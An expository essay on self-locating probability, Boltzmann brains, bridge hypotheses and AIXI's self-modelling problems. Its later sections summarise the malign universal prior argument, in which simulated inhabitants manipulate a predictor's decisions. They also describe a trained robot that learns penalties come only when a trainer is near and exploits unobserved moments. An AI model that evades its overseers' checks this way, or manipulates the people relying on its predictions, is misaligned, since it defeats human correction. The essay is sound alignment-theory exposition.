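Program weights work even in an infinite universe because their total is always finite, whereas equal positive probabilities for infinitely many copies cannot add up to one. The drawback is that some copies count for more only because their addresses are simple, and which copies those are depends on the choice of universal machine. Dai later proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first assigning probabilities to its possible locations.

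### First-person probabilities in cosmology

Azhar and colleagues propose a principle of self-locating indifference for turning a cosmological theory into testable first-person probabilities. They imagine a huge number of universes, each appearing as often as the theory predicts, and collect every moment in them at which an observer believes exactly what you now believe about yourself and your surroundings. You then predict your future as if your present moment were drawn at random from that collection.

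In one example, a theory allows two universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. Out of 300 universes, about 100 would be of the first kind and 200 of the second. Together they would contain about 500 observers in your state, 300 of whom would have heart attacks, so your probability of having one is 300/500, or 60%. Weighting the universes by their probabilities alone would instead give 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 67%.

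The principle can also provide evidence about a theory. Suppose 100 billion people carry an undetectable gene and 100 million do not under theory A, while under theory B there are 100 million people and none carries it. A new drug cures carriers and makes everyone else worse. You take it and get worse. This outcome was certain under theory B but had a probability of 1/1001 under theory A, so the odds shift towards B by a factor of about 1,000.

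This reworks a parable that the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki used against such reasoning. They asked whether we should reject a theory that predicts many intelligent beings on Jupiter just because it would make humans atypical. Azhar and colleagues agree that rejecting it for that reason would be absurd. In their version, we compare ourselves only with people in the same state of belief, and the odds change only when new evidence arrives.

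Vilenkin's example of a conference gives a reason to count observers equally. Everyone there wears a hat they can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If everyone bets that their own hat is white, 80% win, compared with about half if everyone bets at random. Azhar and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple model of an experiment, that their principle maximises the expected fraction of observers who draw the right conclusion.

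The principle counts observers only within a theory, and the count doesn't affect any theory's prior probability, so it is incompatible with the self-indication assumption. This avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem but makes the odds depend on where one theory ends and another begins. If one theory says that a coin toss decided between one copy of you and a million, the odds are a million to one that you are in the universe with a million copies. If two separate theories predict the two universes and you consider them equally probable, the odds stay even. It is hard to see why combining two theories into one should make a millionfold difference. The principle also covers only finite universes until physicists solve the measure problem, which is how to define fractions when there are infinitely many observers.

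### Boltzmann brains

The standard cosmological model presents a hard case for all these rules. If the vacuum is stable, the universe will expand forever and end up almost empty, at a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ electronvolts. Random fluctuations at this temperature can produce any object, with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the object's energy and T is the temperature in the same units. One such object is a brain with your exact memories, called a Boltzmann brain after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. The probability is extremely small, but with unlimited time such brains would outnumber people who grew up on planets.

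If a theory implies that nearly all observers in your state are Boltzmann brains, and we count those observers equally, then you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and should expect your surroundings to dissolve into heat. You can't safely treat their failure to dissolve as a refutation of the theory, because a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust its reasoning or its memory, including its memory of having just survived. Azhar and colleagues compare a theory in which every observer in your state is ordinary with one in which only a tiny fraction are. The only combinations with a probability worth considering are that the first theory is true and you are ordinary, or that the second is true and you are a Boltzmann brain. Science is possible only in the first case, so they reject the second theory as useless, without claiming to know that it is false. The physicist Sean Carroll had earlier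 reached much the same conclusion and called such theories "cognitively unstable".

UDASSA gives ordinary observers nearly all the weight without any such argument. For a brain of one kilogram, E/T is about 3 × 10⁶⁹, so finding one that has formed by chance takes an address of more than 10⁶⁹ bits. Many such brains together still have little weight, because however long the universe lasts, only the same minute fraction of addresses of any given length leads to a brain with your memories. An ordinary observer would take about 10¹⁶ bits to describe, even if the description included every bit of a petabyte brain.

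| Rule | A million copies against one | A universe full of Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, exact copies only | even | no evidence against it, but you are probably one of them |
| Self-sampling, all observers | a million to one | improbable, since most brains there would have disordered experiences |
| Self-indication | a million to one | very probable, and you are probably one of them |
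| Azhar and colleagues | a million to one within a theory, even between theories | useless for science |
| UDASSA | depends on how densely the copies are packed | possible, but you are almost certainly not one of them |

### Does anything fix these probabilities?

The table matters mainly because none of the rules is clearly correct, and *Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) argues that none can be. The paper separates two kinds of uncertainty about one's place. Superficial self-location is really uncertainty about what the world is like. If you wake without a clock, you don't know what time it is, but you woke at only one time, which your body's biology determined, so what you don't know is how long a certain person slept. Pure self-location arises when you know everything about the world and still don't know who in it you are. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, a man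 called Dr Evil hears that someone has made an exact duplicate of him. The man who hears this could be either one, and no physical process put "him" into one body or the other.

Adlam first considers whether betting could fix the probabilities. Suppose someone makes five copies of you, numbers them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keeps them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. On waking, each copy must bet on which number it has. If you care equally about all five, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If you care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should all bet on 10, provided that the heaviest copy has more than twice the mass of each of the lightest two. Once you have decided how much you care about each copy, the probabilities have nothing left to describe. Adlam concludes that pure self-locating probabilities work as a "caring measure".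 You may reasonably bet that you are not a Boltzmann brain, since a Boltzmann brain would not survive long enough to benefit from winning.

Adlam uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against the idea that rationality simply requires equal probabilities when we have no reason to prefer one case: we must still choose which cases to treat as equally likely. Suppose we drop a needle on a wooden floor and ask how likely it is to cross a crack. We get one answer if we treat all angles as equally likely, and another if we treat all vertical distances between the needle's ends as equally likely. We can choose between them by looking at how people drop needles. Pure self-location involves no such process, so we have no basis for choosing whether to divide the probability equally among observers or, say, among kilograms of observer.

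Azhar and colleagues' principle maximises the fraction of observers who are right. The best reply is that this is the right goal only if every observer already counts equally. Adlam concludes that we should not use pure self-locating probabilities to confirm theories about multiverses at all.

Adlam's distinction survives an argument from Azhar and colleagues. They imagine five new clones of a person in rooms numbered 1 to 5, and a fair random device that gives each clone a second number from 1 to 5. A bet on either number pays equally well on average. If the experimenters repeat this many times and label the two records X and Y, the clones can't tell which record is which, so it seems arbitrary to allow probabilities for one number and not for the other. However, whichever room a clone is in, the device is equally likely to give it any of the five numbers. The clone should therefore assign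 each possible second number a probability of 1/5 whatever it believes about its room, but nothing comparable fixes its belief about the room.

A better reply is that science needs some rule of this kind. Azhar and colleagues imagine a theorist who holds that the cosmic background radiation is 5 degrees above absolute zero, although the measured value is about 2.7. If we may place ourselves anywhere in a very large universe, the theorist can say that we are among the rare observers who get an unusual reading, and no measurement can count against the theory. This shows that cosmologists need some weighting, but not that it must be an equal one.

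Adlam's objection also applies to weighting by program length, because no physical process draws random programs and places us in their output. Hutter rightly lists universal self-sampling as an assumption. It has to be justified by the predictions it allows, and it does better than equal counting on Boltzmann brains.

### Starting from the observer

Müller's *Law without law* treats the weights as laws of nature rather than advice about what to believe. In this theory, the universal prior gives the objective chances of an observer's next state. An insect walking over the edge of a table therefore has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it has no beliefs. The state includes everything in the observer's memory, conscious or not, and what it is observing now. Each step adds one bit to the state, and Müller rescales the chances of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. The theory predicts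 only what holds for every choice of universal machine.

Müller first shows that regularities tend to last. The result covers any yes-or-no test of the observer's state that a program can carry out, provided that a state which has passed can always pass again after one more bit. If the answer has been yes every time so far, the chance of a no at the next step tends to zero, fast enough that the sum of these chances over all steps is finite. This also holds for odd rules such as "the last bit is 1 until step one billion, and 0 after that", but they take longer to become established because they need longer programs.

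The main theorem extends this to whole systems of probabilistic laws. As in Müller's paper with McQueen, simpler laws have a higher guaranteed minimum chance of describing the observer's experiences in the long run. An observer whose experiences come to follow such a law can predict them well by modelling the computation that a short program for the law would carry out. Müller identifies this computation with what the observer calls the external world. The computation starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated, so an observer who traces it backwards arrives at something like a big bang.

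Other people are harder to account for. Suppose Alice meets Bob in her world. The laws of that world give probabilities for what Bob's brain will register next, but Bob's own experience follows the universal prior applied to his state. Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge if Bob keeps gaining information and never forgets any. While Bob's state is still short, they can differ. Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watch the next sunrise, even though Bob's own next experience is unlikely to be of a sunrise. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie". The state Alice sees still has a first-person perspective, but it is a very unlikely continuation of the Bob she knew.

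*Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, discusses Boltzmann brains through an observer called Bambi. In this account, her next experience depends on the universal prior, not on how many copies of her exist in some world. A continuation of her orderly past has a short description, while a sudden collapse into random heat needs many more bits. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) concludes that betting on being a Boltzmann brain is always a mistake, however many of them exist.

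Müller acknowledges other gaps in the 2017 theory besides the assumption of perfect memory. He has not proved that the chances always settle on some computable law, and the results describe only the long run. An unusual choice of universal machine can give the next bit almost any probability, and convergence may then take longer than a human life. He hopes that the theory's success in ordinary physics would justify trusting its claims about stranger cases. But successful predictions that the theory shares with ordinary physics support both equally.

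Two further objections seem more serious. The first is that the main theorem guarantees the largest chances to the simplest laws, and a law that prints zeros forever is much simpler than our physics. The theory explains why an observer with a rich, orderly memory should expect more of the same, but not why such observers should be common. The second is that an observer's experience can never end, because the rescaling removes the probability that the universal prior leaves for strings that stop. This makes Müller's later claim, that switching off a computer simulation does not generally end the lives of those inside it, less surprising, at least in this version of the theory.

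Müller now calls the approach algorithmic idealism. He has reduced it to two general postulates that several mathematical theories could satisfy, and he applies it to puzzles such as teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the original as too strongly worded in places and presents the approach as an active research programme rather than a settled solution.

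## How a state of the world becomes an observation

Even an observer that knows its exact place in the world cannot predict what it will see there from a physical theory alone, because the theory describes particles or fields, while the observer receives colours, sounds or bits. A robot with a perfect theory could calculate the electric field at every point of its camera, but its memory contains pixel values. To check the theory, it needs a rule that converts fields into pixel values.

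In Hutter's pair (q, s), the observer program s specifies both the observer's location and how a state of the world is converted into an observation. Rob Bensinger calls this conversion a bridge rule in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), a post he wrote from notes by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the agent considers more or less probable and revises on evidence, as it does its hypotheses about physics.

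The rule fixes what programmers call a type error, a comparison between different kinds of thing, such as a number and a picture. Using the same words for states of the world and observations wouldn't fix it. An agent could call the parts of its world cyan, magenta and yellow, like the colours it sees, but it would still need to know whether the part it calls cyan makes it see cyan.

### Cai and the nine tiles

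Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which has seen sixteen colours in groups of four: CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. The letters stand for cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai starts by believing that it is a black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. In this simple cellular automaton, every tile is white, grey or black, and changes by fixed laws that depend only on the tiles directly beside, above and below it. Cai assumes that the colours in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It can't see the corners and has to infer them.

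Bensinger gives Cai two hypotheses that fit everything so far. Under Hypothesis A, black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, without exception. The physics is more complicated:

- Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.
- A white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the opposite side turns black instead.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

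Hypothesis B keeps only the swapping law and adds an exception to the link: a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black tile would.

The bottom row and Cai itself stay black under both hypotheses. The table shows the other five tiles in order from the west, over the top, to the east, with w for white, g for grey and b for black. A swap turns a grey tile white and the white tiles next to it grey, so one grey tile can become two.

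| Step | Tiles under A | Cai sees | Tiles under B | Cai sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w w w w g | CYYM | w w w w g | CYYM |
| 2 | w w w g w | CYYY | w w w g w | CYYY |
| 3 | w w b w g | CYCM | w w g w g | CYCM |
| 4 | w w w g w | CYYY | w g w g w | CYYY |
| 5 | w w b w g | CYCM | g w g w g | CMCM |

At step 3, Cai sees cyan to the north. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile has turned black. Under Hypothesis B, it is grey and only looks black, and the grey then spreads, reaching the west at step 5. The next group of colours will therefore refute at least one hypothesis.

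### The price of a link

Until then, Cai can compare their lengths in bits, some of which we can count. A starting grid of nine tiles in three shades takes about 14 bits. There are 6 ways to match three colours to three shades and 24 ways to match four positions to four directions, so the plain link takes about 7 bits. Specifying the exception means choosing one of four directions, one of three shades and one of two wrong colours, which takes about 5 more. We have to make up figures for the laws, say 40 bits for Hypothesis A and 15 for Hypothesis B.

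| | Physics, with starting grid | Link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| Hypothesis B | 29 | 12 | 41 |

Hutter's rule minimises Length(q) + Length(s), so a bit in the link counts as much as a bit in the physics. The exception adds 5 bits and saves 25, so Hypothesis B is the better theory by 20 bits. If we keep both hypotheses and weight them by length, B gets about a million times the weight of A.

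A different weighting of the bits could reverse this. Hypothesis A would win if each bit of link counted more than five times as much as a bit of physics. Bensinger worries that designers who treat the two kinds of hypothesis separately might set this weighting wrongly. Hutter weights the bits equally, on the assumption that random bits select both programs.

In the real world, the link may be much longer than the laws. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, calls the translation from quantum fields to what a camera sees "something monstrous". Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, though few compared with the state of the universe. Hutter's 111 bits for a location would then be a tiny part of s. His rule could still pick the right pair,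 but the agent would need more data to find it. Kosoy also asks why we should trust a preference for simple hypotheses if the true one, with its link, is not simple.

In her example of what can go wrong, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and all the pixels turn black. The AI might now consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds only while some pixel is not black, and that a constant of nature has a different value otherwise. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because it takes a great many bits to state in terms of fields that this particular camera has gone dark. But a program that already computes the pixels needs very little extra code to check whether they are all black, so the AI would give the hypothesis far more weight than a physicist would.

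### An apricot for a universe

Any physics can be made to fit an agent's observations if the link between the two is long enough. Bensinger imagines a theory in which the universe is a single apricot and each of its atoms has its own link to some complex experience. Hutter's sum rules out this theory, as it does a table of past observations, because the links have to contain the experiences they are meant to explain, which makes them long.

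A reader of Bensinger's post adapted a similar case from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. An agent could believe that it is a certain rock, using an elaborate code in which the rock's atoms represent the agent's experiences so far. The code will almost certainly get the next experience wrong, so the agent would have to keep revising the code or stop believing that it is the rock.

The opposite mistake is to insist on the simplest possible link, in which a thing exists exactly when the agent experiences it. The world must then consist of objects that have the same form as the agent's experiences. Cai's world would be a strip of coloured squares, with no grid or corners.

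Hutter's sum allows this, and even favours it on Cai's data so far. The theory "CYYM once, then CYYY and CYCM in turn" takes about 19 bits for the three groups and a few more for the repetition, so it is shorter than both of Bensinger's hypotheses. Adding hidden tiles to a theory is justified only if they explain regularities in the colours that would otherwise take more bits to state. Robots constantly meet such regularities, for instance when an object disappears behind another and comes out on the far side. Müller's theory, which assumes no external world, needs no link between world states and observations at the fundamental level.

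### The agent's own hardware

In Cai's picture of the world, Cai is one black tile. A single tile can't carry out Cai's reasoning, so either the computation takes place outside the grid or the world is much more complicated than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour, Cai will eventually need a hypothesis about which physical process does its thinking.

Humans took a long time to link their observations to their brains. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people learned otherwise only by opening the heads of others who resembled them and looking at the tissue under a microscope. An AI might find its own link more easily. Bensinger imagines one that decodes its visual field into 0s and 1s, examines its own chips and finds transistors with positive or negative voltages. To link the two, it would only have to determine whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0, which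 is one bit of information.

Bridge hypotheses can also connect a decision to the movement that follows it, or an internal reading to the machine that produces it. For example, an agent that senses how much memory it is using learns that the world contains a machine with at least that much memory.

The designers could save the agent this work by building in the correct link as an axiom with probability one. But if they chose the wrong link, the agent could never correct it, because no evidence can lower a probability of one. Suppose they gave Cai the plain link and Hypothesis B is true. When Cai sees CMCM, it must conclude that the northern tile is black and look for a law that turns northern tiles black. However many such laws fail, it will never doubt its view to the north.

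Designers also can't be sure enough of their physics to fix the link between physical states and observations in advance. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger points out that people building such an agent around 1900 might have thought it safe to assume that everything physical is a configuration of atoms. A link that is correct today can also become wrong when someone replaces a sensor or adds a processor. Revisable links are risky too, because the agent must recover quickly from bad guesses, and Bensinger can only hope that a robust enough learner is possible.

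### Could an agent do without bridge hypotheses?

One objection is that an agent can learn a bridge without learning which part of the world it is. An AIXI-like agent that holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera could learn how the glass changes the image. That rule would connect the state of the world to the agent's observations, but nothing in it would mark one end as the agent. The agent could learn such rules for its lens, cables and chips and still treat them all as equipment rather than as parts of itself.

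This is right about links that cover only the senses. A fuller hypothesis would also specify which physical states go with having no experience, as Bensinger notes in the comments on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014). The agent can't learn this by experiencing such a state, so it must extend the link from other evidence, such as what happens to similar machines. A bridge hypothesis lets the agent express that a certain chip computes its thoughts, but a good learning method must still find that hypothesis and give it enough weight. AIXI's failure to do so leads to the anvil problem.

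Other critics think the agent needs no separate category of bridge hypotheses. One reader pointed out that Cai could write each hypothesis as a single computer program that outputs colours, with no part marked as a bridge, and make identical predictions. Another observed that AIXI already does this. If S(t) is the state of the world at time t, AIXI's best program will contain some function f that finds the agent's input in that state, and the agent expects to see f(S(t)).

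Both readers are right about prediction. The conversion is still in the program and still adds bits to its length. But marking the conversion is useful for other purposes. An agent whose camera has been replaced can keep its model of physics and revise only the conversion. An agent with goals about the world must also be able to distinguish what is true of the world from what merely appears on its camera.

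Bensinger argues that even an agent that fully understood the world would need to distinguish its perceptions from its beliefs. He supports this by removing one part at a time from his example agent, Cai. Without perceptions, Cai has only a fixed picture of the world. Without expectations, it keeps seeing colours but predicts nothing. If it has both but no link between them, it collects data that never change its beliefs.

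The one possible exception he names is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which has no beliefs to update. In one version, the agent knows its own program and tries to prove statements such as "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world turns out like that". It would find its own transistors through these proofs, without a separate rule for locating them. However, its designers would have to define its goals in terms of fundamental physics, and nobody knows how to define a paperclip, let alone human welfare, in terms of quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform also starts from the agent's program.

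### Solomonoff induction and theories of consciousness

If links have lengths, it is tempting to use the lengths to choose between theories of consciousness. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) reconstructs an argument of this kind by a blogger called cube_flipper. SI is Solomonoff induction, which means prediction with the universal prior. Computationalists hold that what it is like to be a brain depends only on the computations it carries out, so a perfect digital simulation of the brain would have the same experiences. Physicalists, in the sense used here, identify experience with a specific physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. The argument has five premises:

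1. We should believe what Solomonoff induction would believe.
2. The best model of our observations consists of physics, a link that gives the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to our own region.
3. Computationalist links are longer than physicalist ones.
4. Physicalist links fit our experience at least as well.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of the link.

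The conclusion is that we should prefer physicalism. The reason for the third premise is that a physicalist link only has to identify a pattern in a field. A computationalist link must also identify the logic gates in the electrical components, the machine code in the logic gates and the program in the machine code, and each layer adds bits.

The post's author leans towards computationalism and suspects that a short definition of what it takes for any physical system to carry out a computation could cover all the layers. But there is no accepted definition, and a correct one might turn out to be uncomputable, so no program could use it. One reader objected that a person who kept moving to new hardware would need a new physicalist link every time. The author replied that a physicalist would expect the experience to change with the hardware, or would say that the person is wrong to think it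 hasn't.

The first premise is also open to doubt. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes Solomonoff's theory as a failed attempt to satisfy two plausible requirements about computability. The argument that it fails goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Sterkenburg also criticises the claim that the theory provides a foundation for Ockham's razor. The post's author accepts that Solomonoff induction may not be exactly right but finds a preference for simple theories hard to give up.

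More basically, someone has to write the experience down as a string before Solomonoff induction can start. If the string records every fluctuation in the brain, a computationalist link has to account for thermal noise, as another reader noticed. If it records only what the brain computes, it leaves out the details of the field that physicalists consider essential. Choosing the string therefore decides much of the dispute in advance. The fifth premise is a further problem, because Solomonoff induction scores only predictions of one observer's string, not whether the link is right about anyone else. For a robot whose observations are the bits in its memory, any successful link must output those bits, so the argument provides little evidence about consciousness.

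### Universes whose inhabitants write the string

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the cost of the link could make the universal prior "malign". The argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes in which intelligent life develops. Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very simple rules and complex results.
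2. To predict a string, such a program must also specify where in its universe to read the string. Conspicuous places have the shortest descriptions.
3. Inhabitants who understand the universal prior can work out which places these are and control what appears there.
4. They have a motive, because people in another universe may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. The inhabitants first write a string that matches what those people have seen. Once their universe is a leading hypothesis, they write whatever will lead to the decisions they want.
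5. Their universe may get more weight than the true theory.

The last step depends on which of two theories is shorter. The true theory consists of our physics and a link to our camera, while the rival consists of the inhabitants' physics, the place where they write and the bits that select our camera. In Christiano's version, the inhabitants choose targets at random, weighted by importance, and the random bits count towards the rival's length. They can ignore every universe in which nobody relies on the universal prior, and every unimportant camera in ours, so they need fewer bits to select our camera than the true theory does.

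Suppose the true theory takes 36,000 bits, 16,000 for our physics and 20,000 for the link, and the inhabitants' narrower choice takes 35,000. The rival theory must also specify the inhabitants' physics and the place where they write. If those take 600 bits together, the rival is 400 bits shorter than the true theory and gets 2⁴⁰⁰ times its weight. If they take 1,400 bits, the rival is 400 bits longer and the true theory gets 2⁴⁰⁰ times the rival's weight. Nobody has worked out the real lengths, and a different universal machine could easily change them by more than 400 bits.

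Critics doubt that the inhabitants could guess the right place, because they don't know which universal machine the decision-makers use. The inhabitants might still do better than chance by spreading their guess over many conspicuous places, and they can write different strings in different places.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a deeper problem, which is that the inhabitants live inside a program and so can study only computable approximations of the universal prior, which may behave differently from the prior itself. Any approximation people would use in practice has to favour fast programs, and a program that computes whole galaxies before printing its first useful bit is extremely slow. If the approximation also includes the inhabitants' own universe, they would have to simulate themselves, and such a simulation always runs behind. By the time it reached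 the moment when someone reads their string, that moment would already have passed for them.

A commenter replied that people often influence a process that they can't reproduce. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The post's author answered that a small error in an approximation can change a system's whole behaviour. For example, a frictionless model of air flowing past a wing leaves out the thin layer that forms at the surface, and engineers can't predict the forces on the wing without that layer. A universal prior that contains agents who reason about that same prior might be equally sensitive to small errors.

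These objections make the argument much weaker as a forecast about real machines than as a criticism of the ideal theory. Even in the ideal theory, the convergence bound limits how often the inhabitants can succeed. If the true theory is deterministic and has 36,000 bits, they can cause at most 36,000 bad predictions. But they would choose when to cause them, and one could be enough if an important decision depended on it.

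## What goes wrong when an agent treats itself as outside the world

An agent that acts can make a mistake that destroys the machine it runs on, whereas a predictor that makes a mistake loses some accuracy and keeps running. An agent has to foresee such mistakes to avoid them, but AIXI's hypotheses leave out part of what would happen.

### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot carries a computer that runs a very good approximation of AIXI. An anvil is within reach, and the robot has never seen what an anvil does to its computer. The anvil problem is that such an agent might drop the anvil on itself to see what happens. Bensinger makes this argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI.

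AIXI can foresee only what its hypotheses can describe, and each hypothesis is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. After the anvil falls, such a program can print a black image and a reward of zero at every step, whatever the agent does, or it can stop printing. But the "max" in AIXI's formula that selects each later action is outside the programs, so no program can switch it off or make it pick a worse action.

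| After the anvil falls | Can AIXI's programs describe it? |
|---|---|
| The camera shows black forever | yes |
| The reward is zero forever | yes |
| The agent's actions no longer affect anything | yes |
| No more percepts arrive | yes |
| The computer stops working out the agent's choices | no |
| A damaged memory makes the agent choose badly | only as interference with actions it has already chosen |

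The first four rows may be enough to keep the robot safe. If it expects zero reward forever, and could have had more, it has a reason to leave the anvil alone. It would still wrongly believe that it will go on choosing among useless actions.

Defenders of AIXI point out that some of the programs it uses as hypotheses contain an agent. One such program simulates the whole room, including the robot's computer. It passes AIXI's present action to the robot's arm, but from the next step on it ignores AIXI's actions and moves the arm according to the simulated computer's output. If the present action drops an anvil on the simulated computer, the arm goes limp and the rewards stop. The simulated computer can't run AIXI itself, which is incomputable, but it can run an approximation, as the real computer does.

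The dispute is then about how much weight these programs get. Bensinger argues that they get too little, because a program that prints the agent's history and then ends it needs an extra rule for the ending, which makes it longer than a program that prints the same history and carries on as before. Xia replies that a predictor which has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger accepts this but doubts that the robot's experience before the anvil falls would look so tidy. Its history would be long and complicated, and every earlier run of bad rewards would have ended. He compares the robot to a person who has burned and cut themselves several times while making toast but would still not conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

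This argument is weaker once the agent has learned some physics. Suppose its best program simulates the room and reads the signal on the camera's cable. If an anvil cuts the cable, the same code reads zero, and a program that kept printing pictures would need extra code. A robot with several cameras could test this at little risk by losing one. However, this evidence is about sensors, and Bensinger suggests that the agent might still expect to affect the world by some other route, much as some people accept that brain damage impairs the mind but expect the brain's death to free it.

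The agent can't learn from experience that it can die, because nobody learns from their own death. People learn that they can die by watching others die and seeing themselves as similar. AIXI could watch someone crush an identical robot, but Bensinger argues that it could not conclude that it could be destroyed too, since none of its hypotheses describes AIXI as one machine among others.

AIXI's behaviour therefore depends heavily on its initial weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine. For a predictor, a poor choice adds only a limited number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that no comparable guarantee is known for AIXI, and describes machines that make it misbehave drastically. If a machine's shortest programs predict a large reward for dropping anvils, AIXI could drop one before any evidence corrected that prediction.

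Xia proposes to correct the weights by training, with a small penalty whenever the robot lifts an anvil or nears a cliff. Bensinger raises three difficulties:

- The robot learns to avoid what its trainers think is deadly, so it will not fear a danger that they would overlook.
- It learns to fear a brief penalty. If it suspects a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, it may decide that the penalty is worth paying.
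- It may notice that penalties come only when a trainer's hand is near the button. It could then go to the edge alone, find that no penalty follows, and conclude that the edge is safe.

### Death as missing probability

The programs that fall silent give AIXI a way to represent the end of its experience. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use them to define death. If the agent has history h and takes action a, an environment ν gives each possible next percept e some probability. The chance of dying at that step is whatever is missing from the total:

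$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

AIXI can't choose another action until it receives a new percept, so the interaction ends if none arrives. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward. They assign the missing probability to an extra percept, "dead", which has zero reward and repeats forever. This leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because the added terms are all zero. An agent in such an environment therefore acts as if death were worth zero, even though nobody chose that value.

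This makes the agent sensitive to a constant shift in rewards, which would normally be harmless. Suppose it has ten steps left and can either earn 0.6 at each of them or jump off a cliff at once. Staying is worth 6 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Staying is worth −4 and jumping is still worth 0, because it ends the interaction before any reward is received, so the agent jumps. If no action could end the interaction, the subtraction would lower every policy's total by ten and leave their order unchanged.

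Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value, but if they are always negative, it takes any action that is certain to kill it. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so and before it could become dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

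The result depends on treating the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on value under ignorance gives an alternative reading, in which that probability could belong to any continuation and a cautious agent assumes the worst one. At the cliff, the worst continuation gives the lowest reward in the range at every step. With the first range, jumping is then worth 0 and staying is worth 6. With the second, jumping is worth −10 and staying is worth −4. The agent stays in both cases, so shifting the rewards no longer changes its choice.

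Caution of this kind can also make an agent reckless. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a chance of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count for 2^−t, so later ones matter less. The values of always taking the same action are

$$V_1=\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}=1,\qquad V_2=\sum_{t\ge1}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

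The second 2^−t in V₂ is the chance of surviving to step t. If the missing probability means death, action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. The agent is then guaranteed a discounted total of 1, and action 2 adds an extra 1 at each step the agent survives. The agent therefore prefers action 2, which is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. If the missing probability really is death, choosing action 2 is a bad mistake. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

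### What survival teaches

Survival can also mislead an agent about how safe it is. Rescaling a risky environment's percept probabilities at each step so that they add up to one produces a safe twin that looks exactly the same to a survivor. If the real risk of death is 10% per step, survival has a probability of 0.9 under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so each survived step multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.9. The odds shift towards the safe twin by a factor of about 8 after 20 steps and about 38,000 after 100 steps, and only the agent's death could shift them back.

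Martin and colleagues prove that if a program can compute the environment's probabilities and AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never goes over a cliff, its experience fits an environment where falls can be deadly just as well as an otherwise identical one where they are safe. An agent can therefore keep a reasonable initial fear of cliffs for life, but if it starts without that fear, it has no safe way to learn it from its own falls.

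### The Heating Up game

AIXI can at least represent death, either as a reward of zero or as missing probability. But Soares describes a game in which the physical process of deciding affects the outcome before the agent acts.

An agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, but requires the agent to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute forwards and very hard to compute backwards. The long computation heats the agent. The box has a thermometer and destroys all its prizes if the agent gets too hot.

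| Agent's temperature | Reward for P | Reward for X |
|---|---|---|
| cool | 1 | 10 |
| hot | 0 | 0 |

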